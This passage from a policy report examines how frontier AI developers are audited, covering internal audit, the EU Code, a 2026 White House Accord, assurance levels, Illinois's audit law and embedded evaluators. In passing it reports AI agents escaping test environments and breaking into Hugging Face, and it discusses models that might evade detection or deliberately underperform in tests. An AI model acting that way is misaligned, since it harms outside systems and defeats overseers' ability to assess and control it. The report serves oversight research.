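| System | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Low | Low | Low |
| All three combined | Low | High | Medium |

Gomez and colleagues reached these ratings by reasoning, rather than by repeating audits at intervals and recording when the conclusions stopped being true. The order is plausible, but events in 2026 cast some doubt on the "low" rating for governance. An auditor who described Anthropic's decision rights in January 2026 would have been describing a policy that the company replaced in February.

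The "low" rating for a combined audit is harder to accept. It is based on the idea that controls at one level can detect or make up for decline at another. Good logs may well show that a classifier has stopped working, but an old test of that classifier is still out of date.

### Who does the work, and how often

In-house auditors learn how the company operates in practice, and its secrets stay inside the company. But outsiders may doubt that the company can audit itself impartially, and an engineer who moves from the safety team to audit may have to examine controls she helped build. A company that outsources the whole internal audit function can start quickly and gets an experienced firm, but it has to share more sensitive information, and the firm may also want to sell it consulting.

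Gomez and colleagues prefer a shared arrangement, in which a chief audit executive inside the company brings in specialists for particular audits. The most sensitive material can then stay with internal staff, but two organisations have to agree on who owns each finding. A company can change its arrangement as it grows. The British bank Monzo outsourced its internal audit in 2018, later shared the work with outside specialists, and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

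Companies in most industries audit high-risk areas about once a year. If a control breaks at a random time between yearly audits, it stays broken for six months on average before an auditor looks at it. By then, the developer will often have released a new model. OpenAI's agents reached the internet on May 26, 2026, 46 days before they began breaking into Hugging Face. A yearly audit had about a 13% chance of falling within those 46 days, and a quarterly audit about a 50% chance.

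Even an audit at the right moment might have been too slow, because formal audits often take several weeks. Gomez and colleagues recommend rapid reviews of six to eight weeks for unexpected problems. A review that began on May 26 would have finished no earlier than July 7, the day OpenAI resumed the evaluations. More frequent audits also take time from the engineers who run the controls, so Gomez and colleagues would reserve quarterly audits for the highest-risk areas and the period after a serious incident.

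Continuous auditing uses software to test controls frequently and automatically. For example, a program could try every hour to reach an outside address from each sealed test environment. This test would probably have caught Anthropic's open connection on the first day, but not the less direct route that OpenAI's agents found. Someone also has to check the auditing software. If engineers come to rely on it to alert them to failures, the auditors are running one of the controls they are supposed to judge.

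Updating the audit plan takes much less work than carrying out more audits, because it mainly requires the chief audit executive's time. Professional guidance recommends reviewing the plan at least quarterly in fast-changing fields. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that people were closely directing the cyberattacks that used its model. By November, it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did most of the work. In an audit plan written that summer, the priority given to cyber misuse could have been too low by the end of the year.

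### Four grades of access

Professional standards expect a company to give its internal auditors everything they need. At an AI developer, that can include the weights and the details of its defences, which are what a thief would most like to have. Gomez and colleagues sort the information into four grades, in rising order of sensitivity:

- Structural information, such as organisation charts and board minutes, tells an auditor who may stop a training run.
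- Procedural information, such as system documentation, lets her judge whether a control's design is sound.
- Operational information, such as interviews and incident records, tells her whether staff follow the procedure.
- Technical information, such as logs, configurations and the weights themselves, lets her test automated controls directly.

An auditor with only structural and procedural information can assess a control's design but not whether the control operated. METR worked within roughly that limit when it reviewed OpenAI's method for testing whether someone could retrain its gpt-oss-120b model to be dangerous. METR could recommend improvements to the method without using the model itself.

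The audit function needs full access, but no single auditor does. A generalist can read policies while a technical specialist examines logs in a "clean room", a closed environment from which nobody can export data. A company can also limit the time and number of queries, as OpenAI did when it let Apollo Research read the reasoning of two of its models.

Some checks need less access than they seem to. An auditor can confirm that customers are using the model the safety team tested by comparing cryptographic fingerprints of the two files, without being able to copy either. If the company still refuses access, Gomez and colleagues want the auditor to offer only limited assurance and explain how the missing evidence affects her conclusion. The board should also be told about the refusal, since it may be the audit's most important finding.

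### What developers have published

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares what eight developers had published on audit and oversight by late 2025. Anthropic's policy at the time was the most detailed on audit. Its security standard required an audit of the security programme's design and implementation, and recommended testing a sample to check that controls operated, but the findings went to management. OpenAI's framework called for regular outside audits of security controls for its more capable models. Google DeepMind's framework mentioned auditing as one example of a safeguard, and Meta's and xAI's mentioned neither internal nor external audit. The institute found no published framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba.

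None of these provisions amounts to an internal audit function that examines safety controls in general and reports to the board, which is consistent with the frameworks' low governance scores. Listed companies normally have internal auditors, so the parent companies of Google and Facebook presumably have auditors who could take on the work.

In the same comparison, OpenAI had the clearest oversight arrangement. Its board's Safety and Security Committee receives information about decisions and may reverse them. Google DeepMind relied on internal councils, including one for AGI safety. Meta left the decision to a leadership team without identifying its members, and xAI named no oversight body. Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust reviewed decisions under its old policy, while the current policy requires them to approve a Risk Report only in certain cases.

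A power to reverse decisions is useful only if the directors learn of problems in time. OpenAI's committee could have stopped the hacking evaluations in June 2026, but only if someone had told it what the on-call staff had found.

### Commitment 8 of the EU Code of Practice

The EU Code gives the most specific description of these roles. Under Commitment 8, as the Future of Life Institute summarises it, a signatory assigns four kinds of responsibility for systemic risk:

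- A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body, oversees how the company manages the risk.
- Managers throughout the organisation own particular risks.
- At least one member of the management body supports and monitors the work.
- Someone such as a chief audit executive gives the board assurance that the risk processes are adequate, with support from internal audit and, where appropriate, external auditors.

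The signatory must also give these people enough staff, money, computing power and information. It must promote a healthy risk culture, for example by protecting employees who raise concerns from retaliation.

Gomez and colleagues note that the Code lets each company choose how to structure and source the assurance role. A developer could therefore appoint one person with no staff as head of internal audit. This would be hard to defend given the duty to provide resources, but the AI Office would have to decide what level of resources is enough.

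### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and senior executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its text, which commits each company to four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of models during training and deployment, and ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
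2. An internal team ensures that the controls operate as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls operate as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the other three groups, receives their reports and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that the clause on hacking came after Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft does publish its own safety framework.

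The Accord resembles the three lines model but does not require the internal team to be separate from the people who run the controls. A company could satisfy the second layer with a compliance group that reports to its head of research and still have no internal audit. If that group repairs the problems it finds, it will later be checking its own repairs.

The two checking layers also test only whether controls operate "as intended", not whether they are well designed. An alert that always reaches a mailbox on time would pass even if the people who read it cannot stop an agent.

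The Accord carries no penalty, and no agency supervises it. Trump called it "morally binding". Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*, a legal analysis, lists what the text leaves undefined: who counts as independent, what qualifications an auditor needs, how to test, what to report, and whether to publish any of it. The Accord also does not say what the board committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, notes that there is no common auditor or testing method. The companies have agreed to develop standards together, so for now they are writing the criteria for their own audits.

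On December 3, administration officials met the companies and announced dates, which CNA (2026) reports from a White House statement:

| Date | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for implementing internal controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | "Aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the Accord |

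The dates make the Accord easier to check, because whether a company has an auditor on December 31 is a yes-or-no question. The Accord has no legal force, but a company that falsely announced it had met a milestone might break California's rule against misleading statements on catastrophic risk.

The auditors may be in place a month before the standards they are supposed to apply. The White House also says the auditor's job is to "monitor model safety", whereas the Accord calls for an assessment of the controls. The White House's wording may just be loose, but if a company took it literally, the auditor would be running a control and could not assess it independently.

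The board committees are unlikely to have many audit results by the end of January. If a single audit takes 100 working days of effort, as in the illustrative plan, four auditors who started on January 4 would finish around February 5. The committees could still use a first meeting to approve an audit plan and settle who may stop a training run. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) reports that a new federal task force has 120 days to deliver a report on AI's risks and opportunities. The task force was created on October 4, so its report is due around February 1. By then, it will know whether the companies kept to their dates but probably little about what the auditors found. That matters because the Accord leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law.

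### Independence on the company's payroll

Many people will doubt that auditors can be independent when a founder dominates the company that pays them. Schuett himself lists capture by senior management among the limits of internal audit. Other industries protect auditors' independence by separating them from the teams they examine, keeping their incentives independent of launches, and requiring a cooling-off period before staff who transfer into audit can examine their old work.

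The board's control over internal auditors' jobs and pay is probably the most important safeguard. A chief audit executive whose bonus depends on the founder will find it hard to report that a launch the founder favours is unsafe. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA, 2022) argued in a letter about the OECD's corporate governance principles that boards are responsible for internal as well as external audit, and pointed to their role in approving auditors' appointment and pay.

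These safeguards make the auditor depend on the board instead of the executives, so they work only if the board is independent too. Under the OECD principles, directors should exercise objective and independent judgement, but they are also responsible for achieving an adequate return for shareholders. A delayed release may cost shareholders a lot of money, and a founder who controls most of the votes can replace directors who insist on the delay. Even financial auditors, who have stronger legal protections, have endorsed controls that later proved weak.

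Given this objection, internal audit is not enough to reassure the public, but it can still be useful. An employee with full access and a direct line to the directors can find the open network connection and tell them about it. Even a board that puts profit first has reason to want to know, because it does not want its models breaking into other companies.

Outsiders can also test how independent the auditors are in practice. They can ask who can dismiss the chief audit executive, whether she meets the committee without other executives, and how many serious findings are past their due date. Gomez and colleagues suggest looking for documented cases in which the safety framework stopped or changed a decision. If a company cannot produce one, a reviewer should check which findings were still open at each launch.

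## External assurance and the independence of those who give it

An internal auditor can tell the directors that a control failed, but people outside the company learn of the failure only if the directors publish it. Customers and governments therefore need someone who answers to neither the executives nor the board. At least four services that such a person can provide are called "audits", and each supports a different conclusion.

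### Four services with one name

Suppose that Example AI, whose safety officer signed for its biological-misuse classifier from October to December, hires a different outsider for each service.

The first outsider tests the model and its safeguards. In November she attacks the classifier 600 times and gets past it three times. Her results show about how well this version resisted testers of her skill, but not whether the classifier was running in December. OpenAI has supported work of this kind since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged outside tests of scheming, laboratory planning and offensive hacking. After testing GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR (2026) wrote that it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. However much effort testers put in, they cannot rule that out by testing a model just before release without deep access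 to the developer's internal systems.

The second type of outsider reviews the company's own assessment by reading the safety case, asking for the evidence behind it and judging whether the conclusion follows. When METR did this for Anthropic's first sabotage report, it used unredacted internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. Readers can then learn whether a competent sceptic found the reasoning sound. But the reviewer works mostly from evidence the company gathered, and so may never learn of a test environment the company forgot to list.

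The third checks compliance with a law or with the company's own framework. She would report the 310 late account reviews because Example AI had promised to finish every review within 24 hours. A reader can learn from her report whether the company kept its promises, but not whether those promises were adequate.

The fourth gives an opinion on whether the controls operated over a period. He tests records from all three months against stated criteria, much as the financial auditor tested payments. Only this service directly confirms or contradicts the statement the safety officer signed. Like her statement, his opinion doesn't cover the classifier's design unless he examined that too.

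Evaluators have sometimes had to correct people who misunderstood what kind of work they had done. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes METR's early projects with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots of pre-release testing. The companies had given METR some non-public access and free computing credits, but METR still wanted formal arrangements with a commitment to access.

### How sure the auditor is

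An auditor who gives reasonable assurance states her conclusion directly, for instance that in her opinion the controls operated effectively. If she gives limited assurance, she says only that she found nothing to make her believe they didn't. Limited assurance usually involves much less work, mostly asking questions, comparing totals and looking at a few records.

If Example AI's reviewers mishandle 5% of flagged conversations, an auditor who re-reads ten randomly chosen flags has a 60% chance of finding no mistakes, but re-reading 60 reduces that chance to less than 5%. Accounting standards do not define limited and reasonable assurance by sample size, but the example shows why "we found nothing wrong" can be weak or strong evidence, depending on how much the auditor checked. Limited assurance may be a sensible start for a company in its first year of testing. Readers should be suspicious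 of an announcement that a system is "independently assured" if it omits the level of assurance.

The auditor can also report problems in several ways. She gives a qualified opinion if the controls operated effectively except in a stated respect, such as the account reviews in December. If the classifier had been off for a large group of customers throughout November, she would give an adverse opinion, stating that the controls were not effective. If the company refused to show her the logs, she might have to disclaim an opinion, because she could not tell whether the controls were effective.

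The wording of the question matters as much as the type of opinion. Because Jane Example disclosed the late reviews in her statement, an auditor asked whether the statement was accurate could say yes without reservation. The same auditor might have to qualify her answer if asked whether the controls had operated effectively. A company that can choose the question will be tempted to ask about the statement's accuracy.

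### The AI Assurance Levels

These grades of assurance come from accounting. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different scale for AI developers. It defines a frontier AI audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor needs deep but secure access to non-public information. Because this definition covers most of the four services, Brundage and colleagues need the scale to show how much an auditor has checked for herself.

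Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust:

- At AAL-1, she relies heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about a particular system. The authors place the best practice of January 2026 here and recommend this level as a baseline for frontier AI.
- AAL-2 requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements, and she looks at risks across the company. The authors want the most advanced developers to reach this level soon.
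- At AAL-3, she takes fewer assumptions for granted and examines the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks. The authors do not think anyone can do this yet.
- At AAL-4, which they also consider infeasible for now, she can rule out the possibility that the company has deceived her about anything material.

At each level, the auditor could have access to the model's internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, board records and interviews with staff, in proportion to what she has to conclude. If some material is too sensitive to leave the building, a few members of her team could read it on site under a strict confidentiality agreement.

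Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to check some things more often than others. An auditor would examine governance and safety culture periodically, return after a major release or serious incident, and use software to watch for changes in fast-moving parts such as a model's customer interface. Each finding would state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when they no longer do. An opinion that Example AI's classifier screens all traffic might then lapse on the day the company opened a new customer route. This is better than a fixed expiry date, because the company could open the route the day after the auditor signs.

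The highest level is much harder to reach than the others because a dishonest company controls most of what an auditor sees. It could show her one copy of a model while running another, or edit a log before she reads it. If the company has 100,000 chips and she can measure their use to within 2%, up to 2,000 chips could be doing work hidden from her. Whether that matters depends on what a developer can do with 2,000 chips. She would also have to know about every data centre the company uses, including rented ones.

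Even if an auditor could rule out deception by the company, the model might deliberately underperform in tests, and the company might then report a false result without knowing it. AAL-4 is a standard for how far to trust the developer, so a reader would still need separate evidence about the model.

### A compulsory audit in Illinois

Nearly all outside assessment of AI developers has been voluntary. But on July 6, 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which requires large developers to have an independent third party audit their compliance every year. This requirement goes further than the laws of California and New York, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

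According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the audit duty covers frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year and starts on January 1, 2028, a year after most of the Act takes effect. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act. The maximum penalties are the same as New York's.

The official summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists what a developer's framework must address, including the assessment of catastrophic risk, mitigations, cybersecurity, internal governance, third-party evaluations and the risks of using frontier models inside the company. The last item is useful because the worst incidents of the summer of 2026 happened in companies' own evaluations rather than in their products.

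The Illinois audit is mainly the third service, a check on compliance, so its value depends on what the company promised. Suppose one developer's framework requires staff to review every flagged conversation within 24 hours, and they miss the deadline for 48 of 2,400 flags. Another developer promises only to "monitor for misuse where appropriate" and reads almost no conversations, which that wording allows. An auditor who reports every departure from the frameworks will have 48 findings against the first developer and none against the second.

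Both developers would pass under a standard of substantial compliance, which allows minor departures, although the first reads 98% of its flags within a day and the second reads hardly any. Companies would no longer fail an audit over small lapses in keeping precise promises, but readers still could not learn from the result which promises were worth making.

The second developer would still have to write something on every required topic, and it would be easier to embarrass if the auditor had to print its criteria beside her conclusion. Brundage and colleagues would go further and have auditors judge a developer against industry best practice as well as its own policy. That would expose the weak framework if the industry had agreed on what good monitoring looks like.

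Despite this weakness, a compliance audit fills a gap in California's law, because an auditor with access to internal records can find a broken promise that an attorney general would probably miss. The prospect of a yearly audit may also be enough to make a company keep those records.

Two California bills from 2025 addressed external certifiers and auditors of AI. SB 813, in its 2025 form, would have had the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and certification would have helped developers defend themselves against lawsuits over injuries. This would have given developers a strong reason to get certified, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let people report auditors' misconduct to it. Enrolment makes auditors easier to trace but doesn't ensure that they are careful.

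### The evaluators inside OpenAI and Anthropic

Companies have moved faster than the legislatures. In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit "embedded evaluators", outside researchers who work inside a developer with access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic named Accenture, a consulting firm, on September 18 and METR on October 15. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, announced agreements with four research organisations.

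| Evaluator | Developer | Task | Closest service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI could tell | Testing, with some review of OpenAI's own evidence |
| METR | OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | Testing |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations after training | Review of the developer's assessment |
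| Goodfire | OpenAI | Examining models' internals during training to find and correct unwanted behaviour | None of the four; closer to engineering support |
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Review, and possibly compliance |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August Risk Report | Review of the developer's assessment |
| Accenture | Anthropic | Red-teaming, alignment assessments and tests of safeguards | Testing |

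None of these is described as an opinion on whether controls operated over a period, although the White House Accord asks an outsider to assess whether controls operate as intended. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI said its agreements support its commitments under the Accord. Zvi accepts that this is plausible but points out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

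A second METR project at OpenAI might come closer. It would examine the company's monitoring, which is a control, but the two organisations were still discussing the project's scope in November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). If METR only attacks the monitor, the result will be another test of design. To determine whether the monitor operated, METR would need several months of the monitor's logs and of the responses to its alerts.

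METR has the widest access at Anthropic. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. The METR employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the evaluators as they would with a colleague. This looks like a step from AAL-1 towards AAL-2, because METR can look across the company and depends less on what Anthropic chooses to tell it.

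OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months, with access to training data, code and intermediate versions of models, but only for agreed models, periods and questions. OpenAI may withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. METR can set its own priorities within one training run. Transluce has six weeks. It and OpenAI intend to add about eight more in early 2027, when Transluce would also see how test results affect decisions to release a model.

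### What the evaluators may publish

Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers. Those in the first, including SecureBio, investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval, although Anthropic may require redactions, which they can publicly challenge. METR, in the third tier, has similar publication rights and much deeper access. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or practices, and can redact only narrowly defined kinds of information. Anthropic described its other partnerships, including the one with Accenture, as at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights than METR's.

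Apollo will publish two reports on its work at OpenAI. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential material, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. According to Zvi, Transluce may not publish its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers and publish some of what it learns.

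The rule on conversations with employees is unusual. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for two weeks in October. Apollo can publish this only if it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say only that it declined and explain how this limits the conclusions. The rule is partly justified, because the engineer may be wrong and auditors do not accept inquiry alone either. But an auditor normally decides for herself whether she has enough evidence to report what she heard. Under this rule, when the logs are missing, OpenAI can keep a true account out of the report by declining to attest to it.

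These terms are still better than the summer's. When METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring in July and August, OpenAI staff accompanied their two researchers on site, and the researchers' OpenAI-issued devices never left the premises, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report and could redact the broad summary released to the public. The evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions, so readers could not tell how much was missing.

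### Commercial ties and money

Most of the argument about Accenture concerns its other business with Anthropic. The two companies already ran a joint business group under a December 2025 partnership. Anthropic also described plans for them to invest together in a centre inside Accenture that would design new products based on Claude. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

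Financial regulators would probably agree with the letter. SEC rules generally bar an auditor from going into business with a company it audits. In 2004, an SEC judge barred Ernst & Young from taking on new listed audit clients for six months because it had done joint business with the software company PeopleSoft while auditing PeopleSoft's accounts. A consulting firm that sells Claude to its clients and also reports on whether Claude is safe has a similar conflict.

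Accenture can hire far more people than a small non-profit, knows how businesses use AI models, and would survive the loss of Anthropic's fees. TechInformed reports that it announced a partnership with OpenAI eight days before the one with Anthropic, so it has no obvious reason to favour one developer over the other, though it does have a reason not to alarm customers about either. Its red-teaming could still find weaknesses for Anthropic to fix, but outsiders should give little weight to a clean report from Accenture until it separates the evaluators from the people who sell Claude.

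Goodfire is a milder case of the same problem. Zvi cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an assessor has a conflict of interest when the company it examines might one day buy it for billions. Goodfire's work at OpenAI is closer to support than to assurance, so the conflict would matter more if OpenAI later cited Goodfire's findings as proof of safety.

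Payment for an evaluation is a separate issue from the evaluator's other business with the developer. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work and is discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity. By comparison, METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. OpenAI has said it will supply Apollo and Transluce with tools and computing power for their tests.

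Companies also pay their financial auditors, so payment alone does not disqualify an assessor. But audit committees hire those auditors and oversee their pay, and the law requires listed companies to have an auditor. An AI developer, by contrast, can decline to renew an assessment it dislikes. Philanthropic funding removes the fee, but a non-profit whose work depends on access to AI companies still has a lot to lose if one of them withdraws it. The best protection would be to require developers to have an assessor and to explain publicly why they are replacing one whenever they do so. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, as well as disclosure of financial ties and cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors.

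### Who decides where to look

Critics of OpenAI's agreements object most to the company's control over the investigation. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises the assessors' limited access and OpenAI's ability to choose which staff some of them speak to. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the main facts come from the companies' own announcements. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's first assessment is narrower than METR had proposed.

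In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive with them. Von Arx argues that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. An engineer who knew about a dismissed alert might hesitate to mention it if her employer would hear about the conversation first.

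OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Its frontier assurances lead, Lama Ahmad, said the assessors get deep access to the tools and models that matter most for key safety claims. That defence is reasonable for a pilot with a defined question, but it doesn't fit Sam Altman's September promise of employee-level access, since employees can ordinarily talk to one another without an approved list.

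Some limits protect legitimate interests. An assessor who works with several developers could carry one company's methods to another, and evaluators are attractive targets for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key to public models, though it believes nobody reached sensitive information. Its team at Anthropic works separately even from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. This separation is a sensible way to reduce the danger without withholding information from the assessors.

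A similar compromise is possible on timing. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Some delay is prudent, because publishing an unpatched way around a monitor would help attackers. But if the developer could extend the delay indefinitely, it could suppress the findings. A fixed limit, such as 90 days, would give the company time for most repairs and tell the public when to expect the report.

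Restrictions on scope do more damage than redactions, because a redaction leaves a visible gap. Anthropic's security programme had overlooked evaluations run by partners, and an assessor asked to examine that programme as it stood would probably have overlooked them too. A good agreement would let the assessor spend, say, a fifth of her time on anything she chose.

### The OpenAI dismissals

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed were among the sharpest critics of the November agreements. According to Zvi, they had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, and all three regard the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled that during his last week at the company, outside auditors were negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why anyone was negotiating after Altman's public commitment,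 and nobody had a good answer.

The stated reason for the dismissals was that the researchers had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. On that account, OpenAI dismissed them for how they handled confidential material, not for their views on safety. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, treats the dismissals as evidence that self-policing is dangerous. He works with an organisation that helps AI whistleblowers, so he knows the subject well but also has a position to defend. Outsiders cannot reliably decide between the two accounts without seeing what the researchers shared and what they had permission to share.

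Either way, the dismissals may make other employees more cautious with assessors. A company has to be able to discipline someone who leaks its secrets, but an employee who answers an approved assessor's question in good faith should not have to guess whether she will be fired for it. OpenAI could promise in the agreement not to punish such answers. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would protect employees further because managers would not know who had said what.

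### Too few auditors

Even a fully independent assessor needs time and skill. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Six people who each work 220 days a year have 1,320 working days in total. A classifier audit takes 100 days in the illustrative internal audit plan, so they could complete about 13 audits of that size a year if they did nothing else. That is enough to cover the most important controls once a year, but far too few to keep up with every training run and evaluation. Krell's firm sells security services, but the arithmetic supports a milder version of his claim.

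The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how a shortage of time can affect the work. The three investigators had six days on site and, according to Mother Jones, delegated much of their analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. Because they disclosed this, readers can take it into account, which would be much harder if the investigators had given only a one-sentence opinion.

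Brundage and colleagues propose to enlarge the profession through an accreditation programme with several grades, overseen by an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. Accreditation could help a board identify competent firms. However, some of the paper's authors work for organisations that would benefit, including METR, Apollo, Transluce and the testing and certification company UL Solutions. Assurance firms that call for mandatory audits and accredited auditors would gain business from both, and a costly accreditation can keep new competitors out. The proposal may still be right, but this conflict of interest is a reason to have someone outside the trade set the entry requirements. Brundage and colleagues do want a government to give final approval to the standards.

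A government could also do the assessments itself. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that, with only about five frontier developers, this could be faster and more independent than creating a private profession. Anthropic's own analogy also supports this. The company compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. A bank does not choose its examiners or negotiate which employees they may interview, and it cannot end the arrangement after a bad report.

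Brundage and colleagues worry that governments lack the expertise and speed to provide external assurance alone. A public agency would have to compete with private employers for the same small group of specialists, often while offering lower pay, and its leaders might have political reasons to be lenient with a national champion. It could still handle the tasks that need legal authority more than technical skill, such as choosing the assessor and ordering a company to hand over its logs, while private specialists carried out the tests.

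## What a risk-control register for AI safety would contain

A risk-control register is a maintained record that links each risk to its controls and lists the controls' owners, tests, results and open failings. Without one, an assessor with three weeks inside a developer can easily spend the first week finding out which controls exist. With one, she could find out on the first morning. The safety case and the executive's attestation both draw on the facts in the register, so a mistake there can spread to both.

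### What exists already

As of December 2026, no frontier developer appears to have published such a register. The closest public documents are Anthropic's Risk Reports, which contain much of the same information. But a Risk Report is an argument published every few months, whereas staff would update a register on the day a test failed.

OpenAI's internal Safeguards Report contains much of what a risk-control register would need. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), the report lists every pathway to severe harm that OpenAI has identified, the mitigations for each, their measured effectiveness, the remaining risk and notable limitations. The Safety Advisory Group uses it to decide whether a model's safeguards are sufficient.

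Developers have also published lists of controls. In October 2024, Anthropic listed 17 planned security controls without giving owners, tests or results, and said it was withholding detail to protect its defences. At the same time, it concluded that it needed a better process for tracking compliance with its own policy.

Researchers have tried to produce a common catalogue of controls. In *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) pointed out that cybersecurity specialists could consult a US government list of 1,000 controls in 20 families, but AI developers had no equivalent. Three later documents partly fill this gap.

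*The Unified Control Framework* (Eisenberg, Gamboa and Sherman, 2025) links 42 controls to 50 risk scenarios and to legal requirements. Each control has an identifier, a description, guidance and tasks that a company adapts to its own use. The guidance on access controls, for example, names the evidence to keep and the staff to involve, which would help someone design a test. But the framework is meant for businesses in general and is too coarse for a frontier developer. "Establish frontier AI safety framework" is a single control, so everything in OpenAI's or Anthropic's policy would fit in one row. Eisenberg et al. acknowledge that they don't measure how much risk a control removes and that nobody independent has assessed whether their mappings produce compliance. They work for Credo AI, which develops governance software, and they checked the framework mainly with colleagues.

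The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) is broader. It extracts 831 mitigations from 13 documents, including the Unified Control Framework, and sorts them into 23 subcategories. A developer could check its register against these subcategories and ask why any are empty. But the paper records only an identifier, a name and a description for each mitigation, and many of the source documents don't identify the risk a mitigation addresses. The number of mentions is also a poor guide to importance. Testing and auditing accounts for 127 of the 831 mitigations, while the documents rarely mention aligning models with human values.

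METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) comes closest to what a frontier developer needs, because it ties controls to a level of capability and a stage of use. Its second tier for hacking starts when a model can solve half of the challenges that would take a median expert 40 hours. Before anyone uses such a model internally, the developer must have secure sandboxes isolated from production systems, tight control over access to outside networks, and monitoring of all use. METR published the draft in November 2025, eight months before OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment that did not meet these requirements. METR warns that the listed mitigations may not be sufficient for their tier, and because the document is a template, it cannot contain any company's test results.

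Any of these catalogues could help a developer think of controls it lacks, but the control owners, tests and test results have to come from the developer's own records.

### The fields

A useful register needs about a dozen fields:

| Field | Reason for including it |
|---|---|
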